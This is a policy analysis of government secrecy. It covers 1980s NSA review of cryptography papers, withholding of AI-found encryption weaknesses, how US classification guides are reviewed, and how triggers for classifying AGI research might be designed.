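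Researchers sent papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and it seldom asked for changes. The scheme probably survived because authors lost so little by taking part. It was much weaker when someone refused to cooperate. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, and Xerox agreed, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet.

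The scheme seems to have lapsed without a formal end. Cryptography grew into an international subject with its own conferences, and by the 1990s most researchers published without asking the agency. The government turned to export controls on encryption software, which Daniel Bernstein later challenged in court.

It is hard to say whether the review protected anything. It gave the agency early notice of some work and spared researchers a compulsory law. Any evidence that a changed paragraph prevented a foreign government from improving its ciphers would be in secret files. The benefits of publication are easier to see, because bankers, shoppers and the government came to depend on the mathematics that the agency had wanted academics to handle discreetly.

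### What defenders gain and lose when a flaw stays secret

Defenders need time because replacing encryption is slow. Trump's June 2026 executive order gives agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Some equipment has its signature-checking method built into a chip, so the owner must buy a new machine to change it. If the companies had published a working attack in November, criminals could have used it years before most owners were ready.

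A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how much the delay helps. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy can break it. Some of the data is exposed if *x* + *y* > *z*. Withholding a method of breaking the encryption makes *z* larger, at least if nobody else finds the method.

Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption and its records must stay private for 20. Spies can copy encrypted traffic now to read later, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing so. The hospital is therefore safe only if no attack arrives for 24 years, and delaying publication of an attack by two years makes little difference to the records it sends today. Signatures on software updates have no privacy period to add, because attackers can do harm only once they can forge them. For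 signatures, a two-year delay could cover half of the replacement work.

When a weakness is kept secret, defenders have to plan without knowing what it affects. Suppose a hospital uses elliptic curves on its website and RSA signatures on the software in its infusion pumps, and can afford to replace only one this year. If the weakness is in elliptic curves, the website should come first. If it is in RSA, the pumps may be more urgent, because an attacker who forged an update could change the dose a patient receives. The hospital's managers don't know where the weakness is, so they may spend the year's money on the wrong system.

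The official advice doesn't solve this. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's steps, which are sensible for any organisation with old encryption. Operators should inventory their cryptography, write the new standards into contracts and choose equipment that can accept new algorithms. The agency gives priority to signatures on firmware, the software built into devices, because the signatures are hard to replace later. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it also says operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, but isolation is impractical for a system like a hospital's public website.

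Defenders also can't check whether the claim justifies the expense. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the kind of model that made the discoveries, and the NSA has wanted faster migration for years, so all three benefit if the public takes the threat seriously. Their interests are a reason to want evidence, but they don't suggest that the claim is false. Eight large companies supported the warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic are spending their own money to migrate on a much faster schedule. The spending is better evidence than the statements, though it doesn't show how large the weakness is.

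A company can provide evidence of a discovery without publishing the method. If it can factor large numbers that nobody else can, it could publish the factors of a well-known test number. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors, which would reveal almost nothing about how the company found them. But rivals would learn that a practical method exists, which might persuade them to look for it. This kind of demonstration also wouldn't work for a weakness that cuts the computation an attack needs by a factor of a thousand but still leaves the attack impractical.

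An independent panel could review secret findings and announce which families of algorithm to replace first. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could do this, as it saw some of the lattice work early and published its own judgement of the danger. Neither the companies nor the agencies have announced such a review. Naming the algorithms would give attackers a clue about where to look, so the panel would have to judge whether defenders could act on it faster. Defenders may not be able to when an algorithm is widely used, because a skilled attacker needs only a good idea and they must replace millions of machines.

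The NSA is a poor choice as the only judge of that question. It protects American systems and also breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that foreign governments haven't repaired could be useful to it. There is no evidence that this influenced its advice in December, and it told the public to move to stronger encryption quickly, which would eventually remove the advantage. But the 2026 arrangement has no known equivalent of the outside committee that the 1981 scheme offered authors.

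### Where the comparison with the 1980s breaks down

When an author agreed to remove a passage from a manuscript under the voluntary review, keeping it secret depended mainly on that author and a few colleagues. When an AI model makes a discovery, the company can keep the result secret, but it still has the model that produced it. Another employee could ask the model for the same thing the following week, and so could a customer if the company released the model without new restrictions.

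OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also block honest researchers. A cryptographer who wants to know whether a new cipher is safe has to try to break it, and a filter can't easily distinguish that request from an attacker's. The review group has urged laboratories to work with the wider cryptographic community. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* summarises the views of experts who also want laboratories to share which attacks failed and how much effort they took. If each company allows only a small team to do such work, outsiders will learn less about which algorithms deserve trust.

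The NSA has one advantage that it lacked in 1981. Academics build careers on publication, so agreeing to stay silent hurt them professionally, whereas an AI company can earn money from a model without publishing its mathematical results. There are also few leading companies to persuade, and they know from the Fable 5 episode what an unhappy government can do, which makes a voluntary request harder to refuse.

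However, even if every company the government can persuade stays silent, that may not be enough. A second laboratory with a comparable model could reach the same result within months, and that laboratory might be abroad or planning to release its model's weights. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries make this plausible, although they prove it only if both companies found the same weakness. The companies themselves note that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is stronger against the reported pause than against withholding a method, because a pause also stops the laboratories from learning what a rival may soon find.

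An agreement to withhold an AI discovery therefore needs conditions for ending the delay. Under the 1981 scheme, an author could end it by publishing. For a flaw in widely used encryption, the companies and the government could agree to release the details once the main internet services have moved to the new standards, or sooner if there are signs that someone else has found the flaw. The second condition would be hard to apply, because an intelligence service that found the flaw would try to conceal its discovery.

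## How guidance is reviewed, and what reviews have changed

U.S. government agencies must review their classification guides at least every five years, whereas a company that withholds a discovery can leave that decision alone indefinitely. Staff, members of the public, Congress and the president can press for changes between reviews. Since 2010, agencies have cancelled or merged hundreds of guides, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped protecting the facts those guides listed.

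### Five ways to change a guide

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by the owner | The office that wrote the guide, or staff who use it | An original classification authority | Weeks or months at the quickest agencies, up to five years at others |
| Five-year review | The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) | Each agency, for its own guides | Nine months to a year in the latest round |
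| Formal challenge | Anyone with authorised access to the information | The agency, then an appeals panel | The agency should answer within 60 days, but an appeal takes longer |
| Declassification request | Anyone, including members of the public | The agency, then the same panel | Often over a year at the agency, and sometimes about a decade on appeal |
| Order from above | The president, Congress or a senior official | Usually the agency, within the terms of the order | Months if there is a deadline, otherwise open-ended |

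An agency can update its guidance quickly if it chooses to. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps, keeps all its guidance in one searchable guide, and any employee can propose a change through the search tool. A working group considers the proposal and takes it to the responsible official. The agency publishes each decision once the official approves it and issues a new edition about every six months, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022). The Department of Energy (2022) similarly sends out new rulings in short bulletins and adds them to the full guide at its next revision.

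The five-year review starts with a memorandum from ISOO. ISOO sent the latest one on 9 December 2021 and published the agencies' reports in August 2023 (ISOO 2023). The next round is due by 2027. ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the president's order. But that power doesn't cover an ordinary disagreement about how much damage a disclosure would do, so an agency mostly judges its own guides.

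Formal challenges rarely get as far as an appeal. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives, received one in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). It came from someone at the NSA, and the panel upheld the agency's decision but told it to mark the individual parts of the information more precisely. At the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, nobody had made a formal challenge since 2017, according to ODNI's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review for Fiscal Year 2022* (2022). Staff may still disagree with some decisions, since many may not think a challenge is worth the trouble. At the Department of Energy, by contrast, decisions to declassify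 typically begin with a challenge from people who use the guides.

A declassification request asks an agency to release particular records, so even a successful one may leave the guide unchanged. The process can also be very slow. In the 2024 fiscal year, the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn. It received 34 new ones, and about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace, the queue would take roughly 50 years to clear. One of the appeals it decided, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had a case number from 2014. According to ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), more than half of the waiting appeals arose because an agency had not answered the original request within a year. Six people had filed nearly 80% of them, so a few persistent requesters account for part of the delay.

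Orders from above to review classification have had mixed results. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to check whether it had classified its space programmes properly and to make any necessary changes by late July 2022. In May 2022 a senior official told senators that the programmes were "probably appropriately classified", though the department might rewrite its guide for classifying them, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon may rethink how it determines which space programs are classified* (2022).

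The White House started a much broader reform of classification in June 2022. ISOO reported that the talks between agencies had produced no new policies by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Many agencies had also delayed their programmes for controlled unclassified information while they waited for new rules. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, was still evaluating structural reforms in 2025.

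### What three rounds of review produced

The first government-wide review ended in 2012. Officials at 25 agencies examined 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869 (28%), according to the National Coalition for History. Some agencies also changed the rules in their guides. The Department of Energy, for example, exempted fewer subjects from automatic declassification, which normally ends secrecy after 25 years, and replaced unpredictable declassification events with fixed dates. Other agencies found they needed more guidance, and the Justice Department wrote five new guides.

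Agencies' effort on the Fundamental Classification Review varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Bumpy Start for Fundamental Classification Review* reports that ODNI left the review out of its plan for carrying out the president's order. Pacific Command, one of the military's regional headquarters, thought the review was a Department of Energy programme that didn't concern it. European Command had already finished its review and reported "no inefficiencies".

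During the second round, which ended in 2017, NGA merged all its guidance into the single guide it still uses. It also began writing "Value", "Damage" and "Unclassified" statements, like those in the Larch guide, for its classified items, although the president's order doesn't require them. By June 2017 it had written them for 292 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NGA expected a forthcoming revision of the Pentagon's manual to extend the practice to the whole department.

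For the 2022 round, ISOO's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* lists public reports from 18 agencies. The results at three of the most important ones were:

| | Department of Defense | Department of Energy | ODNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides reviewed | 2,139 | 128 | 45 |
| Guides cancelled | 283 | 1 (recommended) | 0 |
| Guides consolidated or superseded | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Periods of secrecy lengthened | 3 | 12 (recommended) | 0 |
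| Periods of secrecy shortened | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Pentagon finished with 1,810 guides, 15% fewer than it started with. Subtracting the cancelled and merged guides from the original total leaves 1,764, so offices probably added new ones during the review.

At the Department of Energy, 88 of the 128 guides contained topics classified under the president's order. Staff checked all 3,374 of these topics. They recommended longer secrecy for 12, new exemptions from automatic declassification for 6 and the removal of exemptions from 2. These 20 recommendations covered at most 0.6% of the topics, and 18 of them were for more secrecy.

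The Pentagon also considered writing a single guide for all its AI work. The officials responsible decided this wasn't feasible, because AI was developing quickly and the department's projects were too varied. They instead recommended setting common principles and leaving detailed rulings to individual programmes' guides.

### Does cancelling a guide release information?

Cancelling a guide stops staff from using it to mark new documents, but it doesn't declassify the documents they have already marked, and another guide may cover the same facts. During the first review, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission retired three guides, including one on assessing nuclear threats. The Federation of American Scientists reported that where the information still needed protection, the commission could rely on other authorities, including guides it shared with the Department of Energy. Retiring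 the three guides may therefore not have made any facts public.

An agency can also drop a guide because its subject no longer exists. Between 2017 and 2021, ODNI dropped 57 guides belonging to its research agency, IARPA, as projects closed or the guides expired, and wrote 25 for new projects. These changes were sensible, but they don't show that officials reconsidered whether any information should be secret.

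Merging guides can make the reduction in their number look even more impressive. In 2018 the NSA began combining 150 guides, containing about 3,500 decisions, into four. That would cut the number of guides by 97% even if every decision survived. The NSA was also removing duplicates and resolving contradictions, which makes guidance easier to follow and may prevent some mistaken markings. The Department of Defense expected the work to finish in 2024.

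ISOO's form for the 2022 round made it harder to find out what agencies had released. ISOO asked agencies how many guides they had cancelled and how many classification periods they had lengthened or shortened, but it asked only whether they had considered declassification. The Pentagon could therefore report 283 cancelled guides without stating whether any of the information in them had been declassified.

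Decisions about individual documents give better evidence of release. In the 2024 fiscal year, the appeals panel issued 14 decisions covering 33 documents, declassifying 20 in full and 6 in part. People had cared enough about these documents to pursue them for years, so the share declassified is weak evidence about classified records in general. But the decisions show that agencies had kept some material secret that other officials thought the public could see.

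### Why revision is slow

An official who removes an item from a guide may get the blame if an adversary later uses the information, but one who leaves it there is unlikely to hear about an engineer who repeated an experiment because the earlier results were secret. Officials therefore have an incentive to keep items secret. In the 2022 round, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy together lengthened or proposed to lengthen 15 periods of secrecy and shortened one. These figures are consistent with that incentive but don't prove that it caused the changes, because some of the original periods may have been too short.

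Several agencies may also share responsibility for the same subject. When the Department of Energy writes a guide with other agencies, each of them joins the working group, comments on the final draft and must sign the finished guide. This prevents one agency from releasing another's secrets, but it also lets the most cautious agency delay a change that all the others want. NGA doesn't face this problem when it revises its own guide, which partly explains why its revisions are fast.

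Reviewers need to understand both the classification rules and the subject, and few people do. New guide writers at the Department of Energy typically spend up to three months reviewing documents full time before they start writing. The director of the department's classification office makes nearly all of its original classification decisions. ODNI used to place classification specialists in its busiest offices, but stopped because of staff shortages. European Command was still reviewing its guides when the 2022 round ended, which it also blamed on staff numbers and competing priorities.

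ISOO is too small to make up for this. It had about 20 staff in 2023, who also supported the declassification board. In the 2024 fiscal year it examined nine guides from three agencies and found faults in eight. For example, two didn't give a classification level for each item, and three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgement. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but agencies had chosen to rely on them, and their own reviews should have caught such basic faults.

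Old markings also stay on documents after the guidance changes. Suppose the official in charge of the invented Larch project decides in 2028 that the project's computing budget no longer needs protection, and updates that row of the guide. Hundreds of existing briefings will still have the budget marked Confidential. An analyst who summarises one of them without checking the guide will copy the old marking into a new document, and someone else may copy it from there.

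Many staff don't check classification guides. At one agency that ISOO inspected, none of the employees it interviewed used the agency's guide or even knew it existed. Across five agencies, inspectors found errors, including incorrect periods of secrecy, in 34% of the 161 classified documents they read. ODNI's own checks found errors in 56% of files in 2018 and 85% in 2021, although stricter checking accounted for part of the rise. Many of these were probably errors of form rather than needless secrets, but they show that a change in a guide would not reliably reach the documents that depend on it.

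Software could help find outdated markings if it could read the guides. In 2022 only 202 of the Pentagon's 1,591 electronic guides were in a machine-readable format. The State Department has made more progress with old records. In 2022 it began using AI to help review diplomatic cables for declassification, and by June 2024 the system had processed 450,000 of them, ISOO reported.

Finally, an official who is unsure about an item can keep it secret now and release it later, but can't take back a disclosure. Waiting can therefore seem reasonable year after year, even when the information is probably harmless, especially since the delay mostly hurts people outside the office.

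### Why it is hard to make something secret again

Tightening protection can be difficult even for information that has never left the government. In August 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress to let his department return some nuclear weapons information to the Restricted Data category, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. The department had moved the information to Formerly Restricted Data so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use it more easily. Despite its name, that category is still classified, but its protection is less stringent. The category included some of the most sensitive details of weapons design, such as how weapons are armed and fuzed.

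At the time, the law let the department move information out of Restricted Data but not back in. Chu therefore needed an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to give stricter protection to facts that were already secret. Congress had not acted on his request by early 2012.

The Obama administration's order makes it even harder to reclassify information properly declassified and released to the public. The agency head must personally approve the decision in writing. The agency must examine each document and conclude that reclassification is necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. It must also have a reasonable chance of recovering the material without drawing undue attention to it, and it must report the decision to the national security adviser and ISOO.

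An agency might be able to recover a paper file that one archive has shown to a few historians, but not a technical report that thousands of people have downloaded. If it tried, those people would also learn which report was worth reading. The requirement to recover the material therefore works almost as a ban for most of what is on the internet.

Secrecy is easier to extend while it is still in place than to restore after it ends. ISOO (2025) explained in a September notice that an agency may write an exemption from automatic declassification into a guide, so that new documents can stay secret for up to 50 years instead of 25. The appeals panel must usually approve the exemption, but not when it covers human intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. An official who knows that secrecy is harder to restore than to extend has another reason to choose a long period at the start.

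### What the more successful reviews had in common

The reviews of atomic secrets after the Second World War released a great deal of information. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked for a policy on declassification, and a committee of seven scientists wrote it. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* records that the committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three for withholding it. The reasons for release included that the information would help general science and that others could easily obtain it by theory or a minor experiment.

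Scientists also applied the policy. The director of the organisation that had produced a document reviewed it first, and then a reviewer who worked in the field did. If they disagreed, a senior scientist made the final decision. The Army at first refused to release anything that the guide didn't list as unclassified, but after the scientists objected, it let reviewers use their judgement. In August 1946 the senior reviewers warned that "facts of nature" could not stay secret for long, and that trying to hide them for even a year or two would not serve the country. The following year, about 120 scientists and engineers examined around 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. They had an easier job than later reviewers because the wartime project had kept almost everything secret.

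The Department of Energy used a similar approach in the first five-year review. More than a dozen working groups examined over 2,500 topics, looking for those that staff were applying inconsistently. The department told the groups to consider "acceptance of a higher level of risk" even where an earlier analysis had favoured secrecy. In 2022 it asked each guide's main author to review that guide, and set up working groups only for the issues that came up. These reviewers checked whether each topic still met the standards for classification, which is an easier test to pass than whether the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

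This difference may explain why the department changed so little in 2022. But the earlier rounds may also have removed most of what was easy to release. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, but an independent group could test them by re-examining a sample of the topics the authors left unchanged.

NGA's reform had different advantages. The agency's director supported it, and unnecessary secrecy hinders the agency's work, which it often needs to share with people who don't have clearances. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, told the Federation of American Scientists that the NSA and the agency that runs spy satellites might be able to copy the model. He thought this would be harder at the Central Intelligence Agency and the military intelligence services, which have less centralised management and more limited technology, and he also expected "institutional resistance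 to wholesale change".

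## Revising guidance for artificial general intelligence

A limited search of public sources in early December 2026 found no classification guide, bill or official directive on classifying AGI research. One could still exist, because agencies don't publish their guides, the annex to NSPM-11 is classified, and a short provision is easy to miss in the long annual defence and intelligence authorization bills. Several public documents deal with closely related subjects, but not with classifying AGI research.

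### What Congress and the agencies have written

The nearest provision is section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year, part of a yearly series of acts that set defence policy. The act became law in December 2025 and required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee six duties, including writing a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecasting which technologies could lead to such systems, and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing them. None of the duties mentions classifying research, and the section's definitions don't cover AGI. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have called the group the Artificial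 General Intelligence Steering Committee.

The committee must send Congress an unclassified report by 31 January 2027. The report may have a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee could decide that its duty to write a policy on "governance" covers secrecy. One of its members is the under secretary for intelligence and security, whose office issued the Pentagon's manual on writing classification guides.

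The committee may not have enough time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, although the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. They note that Congress gave it no staff or budget, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are very senior and already busy, so they may leave the work to subordinates and put off the harder disagreements.

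Two other provisions of the same act protect AI but do not specify which facts are secret. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to set security standards for contractors that develop or host AI, and to consider how much the standards would slow those contractors down. A contractor could meet all of these standards and still not know whether its engineers may describe a training method at a conference.

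The bills now under discussion have other aims. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid the most capable systems, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their summary of the bill doesn't mention classification. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on data centres, the safety of frontier models, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Classification could come up under national security, but the firm doesn't list it as a priority.

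Mark and Scher come closer to describing a classification scheme for AI research. Under the scheme they analyse, researchers would publish their findings once the government had declassified them. They compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, which implies that controlling the chips isn't enough. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. ISOO raised a similar concern in its March 2026 notice on using AI with classified material, observing that the technology often advances faster than agencies can write guidance.

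### Five decisions

An agency revising its guidance for AGI would first have to decide which items to cover. "AGI research" is too broad, because staff must be able to match each row of a guide to a particular fact, such as a training method or a test result. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that most frontier laboratories in the United States and China probably already understand the general science of how data, algorithms and computing power improve models, so publishing it would be unlikely to change the balance between them. The paper makes an exception for some recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched. Its recommendations concern what companies should disclose, but a classification guide could use the same distinction, covering specific methods that rivals lack and leaving out the general science.

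The second decision is which condition, or trigger, makes an item secret. A project may produce hundreds of training methods, and most will be harmless. The trigger has to be something staff can observe and use to identify the few that aren't.

The agency must also choose who is responsible for the decision. The steering committee would be a poor choice for individual rulings, even though it includes all the armed services. It has to meet only once every three months, and it ceases to exist on 31 December 2027, when someone else would have to take over its guide. The committee could set common principles and leave the rulings to the officials in charge of each project, much as the Pentagon's reviewers recommended in 2022. These officials can act quickly, but they may also want to protect their project's reputation or budget, so they should have to hear from someone outside the project before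 deciding.

Information is usually classified for ten years, which is a very long time in AI. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Even at the slower rate, capability would double about 17 times in ten years, a roughly 130,000-fold increase. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even one year is long enough for the best available method to become ordinary.

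Finally, the agency can name an event that ends secrecy early. An event can match the reason for secrecy more closely than a date can, but it is harder to apply, because someone has to notice that it has happened and tell everyone who holds the documents.

### A label as the trigger

There is no agreed test for AGI, so although the term would be the simplest trigger to write into a guide, engineers could apply it inconsistently. If a row read "Research that leads to AGI: Secret", one engineer might apply it to almost any improvement in a language model, while another might decide that AGI was decades away and apply it to nothing. A laboratory's announcement that it had built AGI wouldn't settle the matter, since its rivals could reject the claim and its investors would have reasons to welcome it.

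The official vocabulary has become less precise. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use the new term in policy and other non-statutory documents as far as the law permits. Those documents would normally include a new classification guide.

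For now the new term covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the statutory definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam fits this definition. But people in the industry use the term for machines that surpass humans at every skill, as The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* explains. The bill from Sanders and Casar uses a third definition, which includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks and so comes close to what most people mean by AGI.

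Depending on the definition, a row in a guide that read "Super intelligence research: Secret" could cover even a spam filter, a machine as capable as a person, or only one far more capable. The official meaning may also change. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), Trump's science adviser had until late November to send him a proposed legal definition, but the order doesn't specify whether the public will see it. There was no sign of it in the news by early December. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, guides signed in different years could use the same term for different technologies.

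The term "super intelligence" is spreading anyway. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will make the term mandatory. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge. Guide writers can avoid most of the trouble by describing what a system does instead of relying on either name.

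### Computing power as the trigger

A threshold based on training compute would be much easier to apply, because staff would know the figure in advance and could mark their documents correctly from the first day.

A computing threshold does not account for gains in efficiency. This is a more serious fault in a classification guide than in reviews of finished models, because an efficient training method may be what the guide should protect. If a new method needed only a tenth of the usual computing power, a row in the guide that covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations could leave both the method and the resulting model unclassified, even though the method would let a rival with a tenth of the computers catch up.

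Researchers also tend to try a new idea on small models before spending money on a large one, so the method could circulate for months before anyone used it in a run large enough to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would solve the problem only until the next discovery, and would bring a lot of ordinary work under the rule. Compute may be a reasonable first screen for deciding which models to examine before release, as De Mooy proposes, but it is a bad screen for finding secrets about how to use less compute.

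### A measured capability, and the eight-hour entry

The remaining option is to classify work when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, as the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 does. Of the three triggers, this one is the most closely tied to the harm, because an adversary benefits from what a model can do, regardless of its name or how much computing power went into it. But capability measurements go out of date very quickly.

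METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, publishes one of the best-known measures. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed doing. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, the longest time horizon listed was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

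An official could have signed a guide the next day with this row: "Methods for building or adapting models that complete eight-hour tasks at least half the time: Secret, for ten years." The row might have seemed cautious and precise, since eight hours is a working day and was 50% above the best value in METR's table.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, six days after the imagined signature. METR later measured the model's horizon at about 12 hours. A commercial model had passed the threshold, so the row now applied to any method the department developed for adapting it, including one that helped it summarise maintenance records. The department's own engineers would have needed clearances to discuss work based on a product that anyone could buy. They couldn't have known on the day of the release that the row applied, because METR had not yet tested the model. If nobody corrected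 the row, it could stay in the guide until the next five-year review.

The official could have predicted that a threshold set for ten years would last only a few weeks. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Growing from 320 minutes to 480 takes log₂(480/320), or about 0.58 of a doubling, which is 52 days at that rate. Even on the slower trend since 2019, when horizons doubled about every 196 days, it takes less than four months.

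METR's figures are also uncertain. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Suppose the January method had put another model at nine hours. A 20% cut would lower that to 7.2 hours, and research on the model would no longer be Secret because a private organisation had corrected its statistics. A similar error would not have mattered for Opus 4.6, since 80% of 12 hours is 9.6, which is still above the threshold. The measurement is least useful for models close to the threshold, which are the cases the threshold is meant to decide.

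A higher threshold would have been harder to measure reliably. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, which testers call saturation, the point where it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data. The estimate then depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In late January, the official could have chosen a threshold between 5 hours 20 minutes, which a model had already reached, and 16 hours, above which measurements were unreliable. At METR's estimated pace, models would cross that range in about 141 days, but they crossed it faster. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, at "at least 16 hours".

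Even a test that looks too hard for models may not last long as a marker of AGI. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3. It puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best model score at release was 0.5%, so an official writing a guide that spring might have treated a score of 50% as a distant sign of AGI. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

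On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. This harness had features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long tasks, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), which treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. A row with a threshold of 80% would have made research on Astra secret under one harness and not under the other. The guide would have to name the harness as well as the test, and then a project could reach the threshold by writing better software, without training a model.

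A description of the capability in words may last longer than a test score, because new test results wouldn't make it obsolete. According to Fist and colleagues, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. But "materially" is open to interpretation. If it covers a model that writes most of a team's code, the condition already describes common commercial tools, at least when someone prompts them. If it means replacing the whole team, officials may recognise that a model has met the condition only afterwards.

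Basumallik and colleagues describe a separate team that must produce a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the method isn't due until June 2027. The team must assess the department's "major" systems by January 2028. Under the law, a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and has moved beyond research and testing. The assessments are therefore most likely to miss small groups working on unusually capable models, which are the groups most likely to need an AGI entry.

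### A better entry

An entry can avoid some of these problems by comparing a project's model with what is already publicly available. Secrecy is meant to protect an advantage, so the entry should apply only while the project has one. The same comparison can then determine when secrecy starts and when it ends.

Suppose the Department of Defense pays for a project called Alder, which trains models to do AI research. Both the project and the wording below are invented.

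| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Item and trigger | Any training method of Alder's own that enables a model to complete, without human help, a task on the project's private list of AI research tasks, if the best publicly available models fail that task under the same conditions |
| Level and reason | Secret, technological matters |
| Owner | The original classification authority for Alder, after a written report from testers who don't work for the project |
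| Expiry | Six months after the test. The official may extend it once, by six months, after the testers repeat the comparison |
| Early release | When a publicly available model completes the task under the same conditions, or when someone independently publishes a method with a similar effect |
| Outside the entry | The project's existence, methods that others have already published, and safety failures, which have their own row |

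Suppose the testers report on 1 April 2027 that an Alder model has designed and run an experiment that two leading commercial models could not complete with the same tools and time. The official agrees that a rival could use the method to speed up its military research, and classifies the method until 1 October. Staff put that date on every document that describes it. In July a university group publishes a different technique that produces a similar improvement. The testers confirm the result, and that week the official declassifies the method, more than two months early, in a short bulletin to everyone who uses the guide.

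The bulletin matters because "automatic" release still depends on someone with authority. Under the federal regulation, reproduced in Chan Robles' *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, information declassified without proper authority remains classified. An engineer who read the university's paper and decided that Alder was no longer secret could be wrong and get into serious trouble. The official should therefore authorise the release in advance and give the testers a deadline, perhaps 14 days, to check any claim that the event has occurred. If they miss it, the information would become unclassified without another signature.

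A fixed date is a useful backstop even with an early-release event, because everyone who holds a document can see the date, including offices that never receive the bulletin. Six months is a guess. It is close to the doubling times that Fist and colleagues give, and open-weight developers can catch up within months, but a particular method may take much longer to rediscover. In that case the official can extend the date, but must justify the extension with a new test.

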